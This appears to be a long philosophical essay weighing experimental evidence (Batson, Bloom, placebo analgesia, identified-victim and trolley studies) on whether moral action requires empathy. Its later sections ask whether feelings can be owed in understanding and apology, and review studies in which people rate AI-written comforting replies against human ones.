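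The percentages fit groups of eleven (10, 9, 2 and 7 women), so a few different decisions would have changed them a lot. Similarity may also have done more than arouse concern, for instance by making Elaine seem like part of the participant's own circle. If the groups were of that size, two women took shocks for someone unlike them when they could have gone home. Perhaps they felt concern anyway, or perhaps they thought they ought to help. The second possibility would interest a Kantian, but the experiment wasn't designed to find out which was true.

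Raising empathy doesn't always raise generosity. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports a test with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Before dividing the money, some players did an exercise in taking the other player's perspective, of a kind Batson and others had often used. The exercise made no difference to how much they gave. But the other player wasn't in any trouble, so the result is stronger evidence about sharing money than about helping someone in pain.

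### Dulling the pain

Another approach is to weaken empathy and see whether helping drops. Painkillers tend to make people respond less to others' pain, and a placebo, a treatment with no active drug, can have the same effect if people believe in it. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, gave 45 adults a placebo painkiller and compared them with 45 whose sensitivity to pain was unaltered. Participants could then reduce another person's pain through physical effort. Those on the placebo chose to help less often at the lowest level of help on offer, and put less effort into helping. Across both groups, people who found the other person's pain more unpleasant chose to help more often.

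Earlier work had found that placebo painkillers reduce empathy, but in this study the two groups' empathy did not reliably differ. A mediation analysis, which estimates how far one variable transmits the effect of another, nevertheless attributed the whole drop in helping choices to how unpleasant people found the other person's pain. These results are hard to reconcile, because if the placebo reduced helping by making the other person's pain less unpleasant to watch, the placebo group should have found it less unpleasant than the other group did. The study was preregistered, which counts in its favour, but the evidence that helping fell is stronger than the evidence for why. The same laboratory had used realistic images of pain to test for a reduction in empathy tied specifically to bodily sensation, and had not found one (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not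 Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*).

Even if the explanation is right, it shows only that empathy is one cause of helping in humans, not that they or any other agent need it in order to help. The placebo group had lived with ordinary empathy all their lives, and the placebo weakened it slightly for an afternoon, which left them no time to develop another motive for helping. They still helped, and a clear difference in their choices appeared only at the lowest level of help. An agent that had always been moved by something else, such as a principle or a settled concern for people's welfare, would not have relied on the feeling that the placebo weakened.

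### The stranger

A man who has been out of work for a year has an interview at nine o'clock. At twenty to nine he passes an old woman who has fallen on icy steps. She isn't bleeding, but she can't get up, nobody else is about, and the ambulance will take half an hour. If he waits with her, he will probably lose his chance at the job. Suppose he ought to wait, although some people would say a year without work excuses him. What could move him to stay?

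Sharing her fright might not keep him there. If that is all he feels, he can escape it by walking round the corner, just as the women escaped theirs by leaving Elaine to her shocks. A wish to do what people normally do wouldn't keep him there for long either. It might have moved Sinclair in a room where the customs were clear, but on an empty street nobody is there to set an example or notice if he leaves.

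Concern for the woman would be enough to make a man wait with her. If he wants her to be warm and safe, he wouldn't get what he wants by leaving, however calm he feels. Driver's example of a physician doing *triage*, deciding which casualties to treat first, suggests that calm may even be an advantage. A physician who felt what each of his patients felt would be too overwhelmed with sadness to treat them. Sharing the woman's fright could still strengthen some men's concern, which matters when it competes with their urgent need for a job, but a man can wait with her without being frightened too.

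Duty might also be enough, but more can go wrong. He has to notice her, which he may not do if he is rehearsing answers in his head. He then has to avoid talking himself out of helping, and at twenty to nine he will find it very reasonable to think that somebody else is bound to come along. Dineen cites Thomas Hill and Adam Cureton, two Kantians who value sympathy partly because it can counteract selfish inclinations like this one. A man with the cold temperament Kant describes would have to resist the inclination on principle alone. If he can, the woman still gets a coat, a phone call and half an hour of company.

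How much the man who acts from duty differs from the man with concern depends on what he is committed to. Hildebrand defines Kantian compassion as the ability to understand what makes others suffer or do well, together with a commitment to act for their good, with or without feeling. Someone with that commitment is already attending to the woman herself, and it would be hard to deny that he cares about her for her own sake. Someone who only wants to have done his duty may decide that calling the ambulance is enough, and he could still make the interview.

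## Situations in which empathy misleads

The woman on the icy steps was the only person who needed the man's help, so he could act well by caring only about her. Caring about someone we can see is riskier when helping them takes something away from others we can't see. In those situations, an agent without empathy might do as well as anyone, or better.

### A child on a waiting list

Daniel Batson, whose experiments showed that concern moves people to help, also ran the best-known experiment on how it can mislead them. He and his colleagues published it in 1995, and *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?* (Peterson, 2017) describes the design. Participants followed an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill girl who was in fact fictitious. She was on a waiting list for a drug that couldn't save her but could make the rest of her life more comfortable. The participants could move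 her up the list, but the experimenters warned them that this would push back children who had waited longer or were in a worse condition.

Among participants told to imagine how the girl felt, 73 per cent moved her up the waiting list. Only about a third of those told to stay objective did so. Moving her up is hard to defend on any moral theory, because it is unfair to the children who have waited longer and delays relief for some who need it more.

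In a companion experiment, participants assigned other people to tasks. Those who favoured the person they felt for agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Their judgment was sound, but their empathy led them to act against it. An agent with the same principles and no empathy for anyone involved would have done what they thought was right.

It is less clear which part of empathy swayed the participants. Imagining how the girl felt is cognitive empathy, and the questionnaire afterwards measured concern by asking how sympathetic, warm, compassionate and tender they felt. As Peterson points out, the experiment did not directly test whether anyone shared her feelings. This matters because the most prominent critic of empathy wants people to stop sharing others' feelings but keep their compassion.

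### Bloom's case against empathy

That critic is the psychologist Paul Bloom, whose book *Against Empathy* (2016) has the same title as Prinz's paper. He uses "empathy" to mean experiencing the world as you think someone else does, which is close to affective empathy. He does not object to kindness, and he regards cognitive empathy as a kind of intelligence, useful to both doctors and con artists.

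In a talk on the book, Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight. We share the feelings of one particular person, so our empathy doesn't reflect how many people need help. It also follows our prejudices, and we feel more of it for people who are attractive or who resemble us. This makes empathy a poor guide when a choice affects many people, most of them strangers. Bloom thinks we would do better to care about everyone concerned and then reason about how to help.

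The problem is clearest in Bloom's imagined example of a vaccine that kills one little girl and saves twenty other children. Everyone can see her parents grieving, but nobody knows which children were saved, not even their own parents. Bloom expects the authorities to shut the vaccination programme down, because no one can empathise with a person who would have died but didn't. He thinks something similar happened in Massachusetts, where the state ended a temporary release scheme for prisoners after Willie Horton raped a woman while on release. According to Bloom, analyses suggested that the scheme had reduced violent crime overall.

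Empathy with victims can also make people more willing to harm others. Bloom's team told participants about an imaginary atrocity in which kidnappers tortured and killed journalists in Egypt or Kenya, and asked how the American government should respond. More empathetic participants favoured more aggressive responses. Prinz adds that empathy is easy to manipulate. He cites evidence that jurors recommend harsher sentences when victims are visibly emotional and lighter ones when defendants show regret. But a stoical victim may have suffered just as much, and a defendant who looks remorseless may have a face that shows little emotion.

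Both critics think other feelings can take empathy's place. Prinz prefers anger and guilt because they respond to types of act and so can extend to victims on the other side of the world, whereas empathy, he says, "is designed for local travel". Bloom prefers compassion. In *Empathy and Its Discontents* (2017), he claims that compassion differs from empathy in the brain and is better at prompting moral action. He relies partly on research by Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki, who trained people either to resonate with others' suffering or to feel benevolent towards them. When participants watched films of people suffering, the first kind of training made them feel worse and the second made them feel better. But, as Peterson notes, the 2014 experiment gave participants nobody to help, so it doesn't show which kind of training would have made them more helpful.

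Compassion may be no fairer than empathy. In a commentary on Bloom's article, Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017) argue that he defines compassion inconsistently, and that on any of his definitions it has much the same biases as empathy. They say that much of the evidence he cites against empathy comes from studies that measured compassion. Batson's waiting-list study also measured compassion. If they are right, an agent that never shares anyone's feelings, but cares about people as most of us do, would be just as likely to move Sheri Summers up the list.

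Bloom agrees with Hume that people need some emotional push to do what is right. So his argument supports the view that an agent can respond well without affective empathy, but gives little support to the view that it can do so without any feelings.

### One face or many numbers

News coverage seems to show a bias towards a single visible victim. Bloom cites the psychologist Paul Slovic's observation that the American networks gave 18 times more coverage to Natalee Holloway, a white teenager who disappeared in Aruba in 2005, than to the killing of tens or hundreds of thousands of people in Darfur. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, officials in affluent Newtown had to ask people to stop sending gifts. *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry* (Kidder, 2021) repeats Bloom's observation that shootings killed more schoolchildren in Chicago that year than in Newtown.

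News coverage has many causes, so psychologists tested the effect directly. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave participants five dollars for an unrelated task and then asked them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of Rokia's story.

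In an earlier experiment, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov compared one sick child with a group of eight, and gave the name, age and picture of every child. People were willing to contribute more to the one child than to the eight together. Bloom uses this as evidence against empathy, but Peterson is doubtful, because the difference in giving was explained by participants' ratings of their distress and not by their ratings of sympathy and compassion. Peterson also asks whether giving to one child was a mistake. If the medicine costs $80 a dose, a donor with $80 can buy a dose for one child, but giving eight children $10 each would be useless.

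Later research suggests that the effect is much smaller. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of .05, close to zero, between identifying a victim and helping. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the comparison between Rokia and the statistics with about a thousand people and found no effect. Perhaps people who see dozens of photographs on screens every day are no longer moved by one. Whatever the reason, Bloom and Prinz can't assume that a typical donor will give twice as much to an identified victim.

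### Empathy for one's own side

The evidence that people empathise more with their own group is broader, but much of it doesn't measure behaviour. In a 2009 study, Xu and colleagues scanned the brains of Chinese and white participants while they watched a needle pierce someone's cheek. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to one's own pain and to other people's, was more active when the person was of the participant's own race. But the participants made no decisions, and the brain activity didn't correlate with how empathetic they said they were. In another scanning study, which Bloom describes, male football fans watched a man receive electric shocks. Their brains responded less to his pain if he supported the rival team, and regions associated with pleasure became active.

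Kidder also describes two experiments that come closer to real decisions. In 2007 Amy Cuddy and colleagues asked Black and white participants about individual victims of Hurricane Katrina. Participants were less likely to attribute complex emotions such as anguish and remorse to victims of the other race, and less willing to help them. In 2002 James Johnson and colleagues had white participants read a statement by a man on trial for theft, in which he apologised and explained his circumstances. They felt less empathy for him and recommended a harsher punishment if he was Black.

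In the second experiment, some participants were told to imagine the defendant's feelings, some were told to be as objective as possible, and some got no instructions. All three groups gave the Black defendant the harsher recommendation. Trying to be objective didn't make people fair, and imagining his feelings at least made them more lenient towards him than they were with no instructions. The gap wasn't simply due to too much empathy for white defendants.

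This supports Peterson's main reply to the charge that empathy is biased. He argues that parochial people have too little empathy for outsiders, and that fewer massacres would happen if people couldn't switch their empathy off. His reply is convincing about race and nationality, where people could correct the bias by empathizing with more kinds of people. It is less convincing about the number of victims, because nobody can feel five hundred times as sad about five hundred deaths as about one, and anyone who did would be too distressed to help.

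### Killing one to save several

A third kind of case seems to favour people with less empathy, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In the best-known sacrificial dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say it would be wrong to push him. Utilitarians generally say it would be right, if the case is as described, because four more people survive.

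In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Such patients tend to show little compassion, shame or guilt. They approved of sacrificing one person to save others more often than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did, but only when the harm was direct and the choice was hard. In one such case, a person must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding. The patients condemned killing solely for convenience, as other people did.

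Six patients is a very small sample, and their injuries affect much more than empathy. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found in the same year that patients with this damage were unusually likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game, even though doing so left them with nothing, which looks more like a short temper than calculation.

Studies of people without brain damage link approval of the sacrifice to low empathic concern in particular. Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Liane Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found that people who approved of the sacrifice scored lower on a measure of warmth and compassion for people in distress. Indrajeet Patil and Giorgia Silani (2014) found that people with more alexithymia were also more likely to approve, and attributed this to reduced concern for the victim. In a later study of autistic adults, Patil,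 Silani and colleagues found two influences that roughly cancelled out. Alexithymic traits were associated with more approval of the sacrifice, through lower concern, while autistic traits were associated with less approval, through greater personal distress.

None of this shows that people with less concern care more about saving lives. Suppose someone approves of pushing the man if the value she places on the four extra lives outweighs her aversion to killing him. Three people might then answer as follows, on an arbitrary scale:

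| | Value placed on each life | Value of four lives | Aversion to killing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 12 | 10 | Push him |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 2 | Push him |
| Clara | 2 | 8 | 10 | Don't push him |

Anna and Ben give the same answer, so a researcher who counts answers would call them both utilitarian. But Ben cares less about people's lives than Clara does, and he would push the man because he doesn't much mind killing. If only four people were on the track, so that pushing the man saved a net three lives, Anna would hold back (9 against 10) and Ben would still push (3 against 2). Ben is also the least likely of the three to donate to charity.

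One way to tell Anna from Ben is to ask what each would give up to help others. In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who favoured sacrificing others in these dilemmas were no more inclined to help distant strangers at their own expense, or to identify with humanity as a whole. This fits the research on psychopathic traits that varied rules and consequences separately.

Whether the change in answers is an improvement depends on the moral theory. A utilitarian will say that Ben is right about the footbridge, although his reasons are bad and will produce the wrong answer elsewhere. A Kantian will say that Ben is wrong because he uses the man as a mere means, and that Clara's reluctance responds to something that matters. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both object to moving Sheri Summers up the waiting list, so that case is good evidence that empathy can mislead people. The footbridge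 case can't be good evidence of this until someone settles the dispute between Kantians and utilitarians.

In three experiments, Jenkins (2019, *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*) found that empathy led people to give more priority to reducing suffering, compared with prolonging life. Here too, it is unclear whether empathy misled them, since a hospice nurse might see the change as a correction, while someone who considers every extra month precious would see it as a distortion.

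### Correcting empathy

Defenders of empathy mostly concede that it is biased, but reply that people can correct the bias. Peterson argues that Bloom and Prinz's case against empathy depends on its being a "fixed trait", like eye colour, since there is no reason to oppose something one can improve. He cites evidence that it isn't fixed: medical students become less empathetic during training, patients notice when doctors have had lessons in empathy, and children who read Harry Potter novels changed their attitudes to stigmatised groups. He therefore calls empathy a virtue, meaning a disposition that people learn over time, that combines quick reactions with deliberate thought, and that they need for full moral functioning. As with courage, people can have too much or too little of it, or direct it at the wrong things.

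This criticism isn't quite fair to Bloom, who says in his book that people can develop empathy and direct it "by acts of will". His complaint that empathy works like a spotlight can still hold, because empathy that people direct deliberately still focuses on some people and leaves out others.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (2018) that people can partly correct empathy's biases by using their imagination deliberately. They agree that spontaneous empathy favours people who are nearby and responds poorly to large numbers of people. But to empathise is to imagine what someone feels, which people can choose to do. A woman who realises that she has ignored a famine because it is far away can imagine a day in the life of one person caught in it. Since imagining others' feelings tends to produce concern for them, this can bring her concern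 closer to what she thinks the famine deserves.

In *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* (2014), Antti Kauppinen argues that the empathy that matters for moral judgment is empathy that people have already regulated by the standard of an impartial point of view. He draws on Hume and Smith, and on psychological findings that people can change what they feel by shifting their attention or by thinking about a situation differently. Evidence that unregulated empathy is biased would therefore do little to weaken his theory.

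The obvious objection is that something other than empathy may guide the correction. The woman decides to imagine the famine because she already thinks that distance doesn't matter. If she can reach that judgement without empathy, then empathy doesn't guide her, though it may help her to act. Persson and Savulescu can accept most of this, because they think reason should direct empathy. Kauppinen has more difficulty, because he has to explain why people should want an impartial point of view before their empathy is impartial. He could borrow an answer from Smith, who thought that we want other people to be able to share our feelings and so learn to tone down the ones that only we could have.

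Kidder gives a better reason to think that empathy can also help with judgement. People who try only to be reasonable tend to be reasonable from their own point of view, and may not know what they have left out. He therefore recommends seeking unfamiliar experiences, talking to people whose lives are different, and engaging with art, so that one can imagine more kinds of feeling more precisely. A white juror who listens to people with experience of racism may notice considerations that calm deliberation alone would never have brought to mind. Bloom would also listen, but would then apply principles of justice. He doubts that he could ever really feel what a bullied transgender child feels, and thinks it arrogant to assume so. The two proposals would look very similar in practice, and neither has the juror rely on her initial feelings.

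### The named child

The donor from the original list of cases has £20,000 to give and has received a letter about Amina, aged six, with her photograph. The money would pay for an operation that gives Amina an 80 per cent chance of survival. Without the operation, she will die. Suppose the same sum spent on preventing malaria would save five children, one for every £4,000, but the donor would never learn which five.

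Her money would save an average of 0.8 children if she spent it on the operation and five if she spent it on malaria prevention. To justify choosing Amina by the number of lives saved, she would have to count Amina's life more than six times as much as each of the others. Seeing Amina's photograph isn't a reason to do that, because the other five children have faces too.

Not every philosopher thinks the donor should count lives. John Taurek argued in 1977 that five deaths are not worse than one merely because there are more of them, since each person loses only his own life. On his view, the donor does nothing wrong by choosing Amina. Peterson would add that people disagree about how much anyone owes to strangers. Both points may excuse the donor, but they don't make Amina's photograph a good reason for her choice. If she wants to save as many children as she can and lets the photograph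 decide, she has made a mistake by her own standards.

An agent that felt nothing for Amina would avoid this mistake, but a person without empathy might make a different one and keep the money. When Small and her colleagues prompted participants to think analytically, they gave less to Rokia and no more to the statistical victims. A machine that distributes a charity's funds doesn't have this problem, because the money isn't its own. It needs reliable figures and a principle that counts every child equally, and if it has both, empathy would only hinder it.

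The charity may still want the photograph to raise the money. Västfjäll and colleagues cite the picture of Alan Kurdi, the Syrian boy whose body washed up on a Turkish beach in 2015, as the kind of image that can prompt people to start monthly donations, which continue after the feeling has gone. Suppose an appeal with a face raises £40,000 and one with statistics raises £20,000, roughly the ratio in the experiment with Rokia. Spending the £40,000 on two operations like Amina's saves 1.6 children on average. Spending £20,000 on malaria saves five, and spending £40,000 on it saves ten. The best plan is then to raise money with a face and spend it where it saves the most children, provided the charity tells donors where their money goes. The failed replication suggests that the face may not bring in the extra £20,000, in which case the charity loses little by trying.

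To use her empathy well, a donor could follow Persson and Savulescu's suggestion and imagine one of the five children with a fever, and the mother who sits up with him, in as much detail as the letter gives about Amina. She would then have to remind herself that there are four more, because her feelings won't reflect how many there are.

The answer changes if Amina is her niece. Most people think an aunt may save her niece before five strangers, and some would think badly of an aunt who stopped to compare the numbers.

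## Situations in which feeling is part of what is owed

An aunt who compared the numbers and then paid for her niece's operation would have done nothing that most people think is forbidden. If her family still thought badly of her, it would be because of her attitude to the child. A patient who needs morphine is no worse off if the doctor who gives it feels nothing, but people also want certain others to care what happens to them, and sometimes they seem entitled to that. If they are, an agent without feeling could act correctly and still not give them everything they are owed.

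### The argument

The argument that feeling can be owed has three steps:

1. Some moral claims are claims to be understood or felt for, and not only to be treated in a certain way.
2. No act performed without the feeling meets such a claim.
3. So an agent that lacks the feeling cannot respond appropriately when someone has such a claim on it.

A shop assistant who hands over the right change has given the customer what she owes, even if she despises him. According to the argument, some other obligations can't be met without the right feeling. The question here is whether the other person gets what he is due, which is different from Kant's question about moral worth.

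Whether these situations require empathy depends on which feeling people owe each other. If they owe affective empathy, then it is necessary in principle wherever someone has a claim to it. If they owe concern or remorse, then someone who never shares anyone's feelings may still meet every claim on him.

### The need to be understood

The philosopher Olivia Bailey has given one of the best-known accounts of why people want others to share their feelings. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie treats it as a leading example of the view that taking someone's perspective is mainly emotional.

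Suppose Helen is furious because her brother sold their late mother's piano without asking her. Her husband knows the family history and could have predicted the row, but he can't see what there is to be so angry about. On Bailey's account, he lacks *humane understanding*, a direct grasp of how someone else's emotion makes sense. To get it, he has to imagine being in Helen's place vividly enough to become angry himself. Anger makes its object seem worth being angry about, so he can't feel it and still find it wholly baffling. Bailey thinks hearing Helen's story, or working out her point of view without emotion, would give him a different kind of understanding. She adds that people need humane understanding for its own sake, because it relieves a painful sort of loneliness.

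Needing something doesn't in itself oblige anyone to provide it. Many people need a spouse, but no particular person has to marry them. The philosopher Monika Betzler helps to explain who might owe empathy by tying its value to particular relationships. In the LMU interview *Feeling what others feel* (2023), she says that empathy between partners, relatives, friends and colleagues creates intimacy and meets a need "to feel seen and understood". She has also argued that a relationship can give someone a reason to empathise, though other considerations can outweigh it and nobody has to empathise all the time. So Helen's husband may owe her an effort to understand, but the man who bought the piano does not owe her that.

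The husband can owe Helen a feeling even though he can't feel it on demand, because he can turn off the television, ask questions and try to imagine how the sale looked to her. If he does all this and is still baffled, he has a good excuse. But Helen still hasn't got what she needed, just as a lender still loses money when a blameless borrower goes bankrupt.

It is harder to show that the husband must share Helen's anger. Harrelson argues that important cases of empathy require neither matching feelings nor an accurate picture of the other person's mind. The empathiser only has to feel something towards the other person that suits her situation, such as dismay on Helen's behalf. *Being Understood in Empathy* (2026) moves further from Bailey, arguing that people feel understood when they and another person put their interpretations into words, compare them and correct them, with both accepting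 that they may be wrong. The husband might suggest that Helen minds about the money. When she says no, he might suggest that she minds that her brother didn't ask her. She might reply that it's worse than that, because it never occurred to her brother that he had to ask.

By the end of this conversation, the husband may see that Helen's anger is reasonable without being angry himself. Bailey would say he is still missing something, and perhaps he is, but it's much less obvious that he owes it to her. If he knows exactly what her grievance is and takes her side, she has little left to complain about.

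People who use chatbots also seem to separate understanding from feeling. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) doubted that chatbots could resonate with them or care about them. They still credited a chatbot with understanding when it remembered relevant details or picked up on feelings they hadn't mentioned. They may have been wrong that the chatbot understood them, but evidently they could feel understood without believing that it felt anything.

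### What an angry person wants

Resentment gives another reason to think that people owe each other feelings. In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, which concern a person's character, the judgements behind their actions, and their regard for other people. He calls the third kind *accountability*, and by regard he means how seriously someone takes other people's interests and feelings. We typically respond to poor regard with anger. In Shoemaker's view, an angry person wants the offender to see what he did from her point of view and to be affected by it.

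This view fits ordinary experience quite well. If a man dents his neighbour's car and puts the money for the repair through her letterbox without a word, she may well stay angry. The view also implies that people who are incapable of such regard, as Shoemaker thinks people with psychopathy may be, aren't accountable, even if their acts reveal cruel characters.

Michael McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012) puts less weight on the offender's inner life. He compares holding people responsible to a conversation. Someone acts, other people blame her, and she replies with an excuse, a justification or an apology. To take part, she has to know how others will interpret her conduct and be able to adjust it accordingly. McKenna thinks her responsibility depends on the quality of her will, but he also thinks we understand emotions mainly through their public displays. An agent that had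 mastered those displays might therefore seem to satisfy his theory whatever it felt.

In *Conversation, Responsibility, and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Nathan Stout objects to the theory on roughly these grounds. He imagines Martin, who has learned from watching people which acts provoke which reactions. Martin blames and apologises at the right moments, but he doesn't see the considerations that make an act wrong. Morality is "a matter of choreography" to him. Stout thinks Martin could take part competently in a moral conversation without being fully responsible.

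Stout then argues that some autistic people resemble Martin. His example is Adam, an autistic man with alexithymia who reacts strongly to other people's distress but can't tell which emotion he is feeling. When someone blames Adam, he reacts strongly, works out which emotion it must be from what people usually do in such situations, and behaves accordingly. Stout thinks Adam meets all of McKenna's conditions but isn't fully responsible, because he can't relate to his own emotions in the right way and has trouble with cognitive empathy.

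Adam's case doesn't seem to support this conclusion. Stout accepts that autistic people have affective empathy, so Adam has the feeling and only needs help to name it. Plenty of people realise months after a funeral that they felt angry there. If Adam breaks a friend's vase, feels dreadful, infers that the feeling is guilt and says he is sorry, his friend gets no less than she would from anyone else. Stout also cites studies in which autistic people had difficulty telling accidental harms from intended ones. That difficulty might lead Adam to blame the wrong person, but his mistake would be about what someone meant to do.

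Martin is more like a machine, but Stout compares him to a traveller who has memorised whole sentences of a foreign language and can't recombine the words to make a new one. If Martin has the same limitation, he will go wrong in unfamiliar situations and people will notice. An agent who never goes wrong and feels nothing is more interesting, but Stout's cases support only an intuition that something is missing in him. The example of an apology makes it easier to say what that might be.

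### The apology

Ruth told her friend Daniel in confidence that she was going to leave her husband. Daniel mentioned it at a dinner, and her husband heard about it before Ruth told him.

Daniel can do a good deal to put this right. He can admit what he did without making excuses, and show that he knows what she lost, including the chance to break the news herself. He can ask the other guests to keep quiet and promise to keep her secrets in future. None of this obviously requires him to feel anything. A hospital that has operated on the wrong knee can admit its mistake, pay compensation and change its procedures, and the patient may value the apology even though a hospital can't feel remorse.

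Suppose Daniel does all of this but adds that he doesn't feel bad about it. Ruth would probably conclude that he hadn't really apologised. One explanation is that he owed her remorse. But ordinary people who feel no remorse usually don't think they did much wrong, so Ruth could also take his lack of remorse as a sign that he will do it again.

We can separate the two explanations by imagining that Daniel is taking a drug that temporarily flattens all his feelings. He knows he wronged Ruth, would make great sacrifices to undo it, and has given up his holiday to help her find a flat. He tells her about the drug. Ruth no longer has any reason to doubt that he is sincere, and many people in her position would accept the apology. Others would accept it for now but expect him to feel remorse when he stops taking the drug. Their reaction makes sense only if remorse is part of what he owes. Acknowledgement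 and repair seem to make up most of what he owes, but reasonable people could disagree about whether they make up all of it.

A machine that gave away Ruth's secret would be in a worse position than Daniel, because it would not feel remorse and nobody could be sure that its efforts to make amends came from anything like caring about her. Writing "I'm so sorry" might also mislead her. The machine could still state plainly what it had disclosed, say that this was wrong, and help her limit the damage. *Computer says "No"* (Curry and Cercas Curry, 2022) points out that a dialogue system can't be held accountable when it mishandles someone's emotions. The same seems true when it mishandles a secret, so Ruth should probably get her apology from the company that runs the system.

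Even if Daniel owes Ruth remorse, remorse isn't affective empathy. He could share all her humiliation and still think he had done nothing wrong, in which case he wouldn't be apologising. He should also be sorry before Ruth finds out, when she has no humiliation for him to share. Shoemaker might reply that remorse without any sense of how things were for Ruth would be about Daniel's own record. A scrupulous man can indeed be so upset at having broken his word that his friend ends up comforting him. But such a man lacks attention to his friend and concern for her, and Daniel can have both for Ruth without feeling humiliated himself.

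Ruth then has to decide whether to forgive him. Philosophers commonly define forgiving as giving up one's resentment for certain kinds of reason. On that definition, an agent that has never resented anything can't forgive, although it can waive a penalty, as a bank can write off a loan. So forgiveness may well require a feeling, but that feeling is resentment, which is again a moral emotion rather than empathy. Imagining how Daniel came to blurt it out may help Ruth stop resenting him, but remembering twenty years of friendship may also help. People seldom owe forgiveness to those who have wronged them, so an agent that can't forgive will seldom fail to give someone what they are owed.

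### Comfort from a machine

Comforting someone might seem to depend on feeling even more than apologising does. Comforting is also the situation in which psychologists have the most evidence about agents that presumably feel nothing, because they can ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write to people in distress.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 556 participants. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. After each account, they read one reply by a person and one by a version of GPT-4, rated both for compassion on a five-point scale, and chose the better one. In the first experiment, the model's replies averaged 4.08 and the human replies 3.50, even though the researchers had selected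 the most compassionate human writers.

In the next two experiments, only some participants were told who had written each reply they judged. The human writers in one of these experiments were volunteers trained to answer crisis helplines.

| Human writers | Did participants know who wrote what? | Model's lead in compassion, in points | Average share of choices won by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
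| Selected members of the public | No | 0.65 | 68% |
| Selected members of the public | Yes | 0.27 | 57% |
| Crisis volunteers | No | 0.83 | 74% |
| Crisis volunteers | Yes | 0.38 | 62% |

Knowing the source reduced the model's lead by more than half but did not eliminate it. In the fourth experiment, where everyone knew the source, participants also rated the model's replies as more understanding, validating and caring than the volunteers'.

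The comparison favours the model in one respect, because the volunteers had trained to talk to callers on the telephone and here they had to write. As Ovsyannikova and her colleagues acknowledge, none of the people who judged the replies was in the situation described.

Research in medicine has produced similar results. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, covers eight studies that measured empathy, in which the models' replies generally seemed at least as empathetic as doctors'. In the best-known study, clinicians rated 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions as empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of doctors' answers. But the doctors were answering strangers on an internet forum, where they are unlikely to be at their warmest.

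*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by an AI model. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it as more empathetic and supportive than those who were told it came from AI, and it gave them more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. Participants were less impressed if they suspected that their supposed human correspondent had used AI. The stated source made the most difference when replies emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings.

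Given a choice, participants in these studies consistently preferred a human when they wanted emotional engagement. ScienceBlog reports that they were willing to wait days or even weeks for a human response rather than get one from a machine immediately.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, studied choice more closely. In their first experiment, 152 participants imagined themselves in twenty unhappy situations. In one, a man goes to finally tell his father how much he cares about him, and finds that his father has died in his sleep. After reading each situation, participants picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and received a reply from that source. Research assistants wrote the human replies and GPT-4o wrote the AI replies. Two more experiments repeated the test with students, and one of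 these experiments used better human replies. A fourth used experiences from participants' own lives.

In all four, people preferred the human deck. *The AI Empathy Paradox* reports that they chose it 57 to 62 per cent of the time, so they still picked the AI deck about four times in ten. When they did, they rated its replies as better than the human ones and felt more heard. These ratings are a little hard to interpret, because participants rated only the replies they had chosen to see, so the AI ratings leave out anyone who never picked that deck.

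*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds the same pattern in other studies. People rate the models' words more highly than those written by humans, but knowing that a model wrote them lowers the ratings, and people still tend to prefer a human. The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones probably write at least as well.

### Owed, or only welcome?

Someone who thinks that people can owe each other feelings can cite Rubin's experiments as evidence. Participants reacted differently to the same kind of machine-written reply depending on whether it was labelled as human or AI, which on this view shows that they wanted more than well-chosen words. The label also mattered most when the reply claimed to share the participant's feelings or to care, as one would expect if such replies are worth less when nobody feels anything.

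A sceptic can reply that the label works by changing what people believe, just as people enjoy wine more when they think it was expensive. A woman who wrongly believes that a human wrote to her therefore gets every benefit the experiment measured. And participants who knew they were reading a machine's words still found them more compassionate than what trained volunteers wrote.

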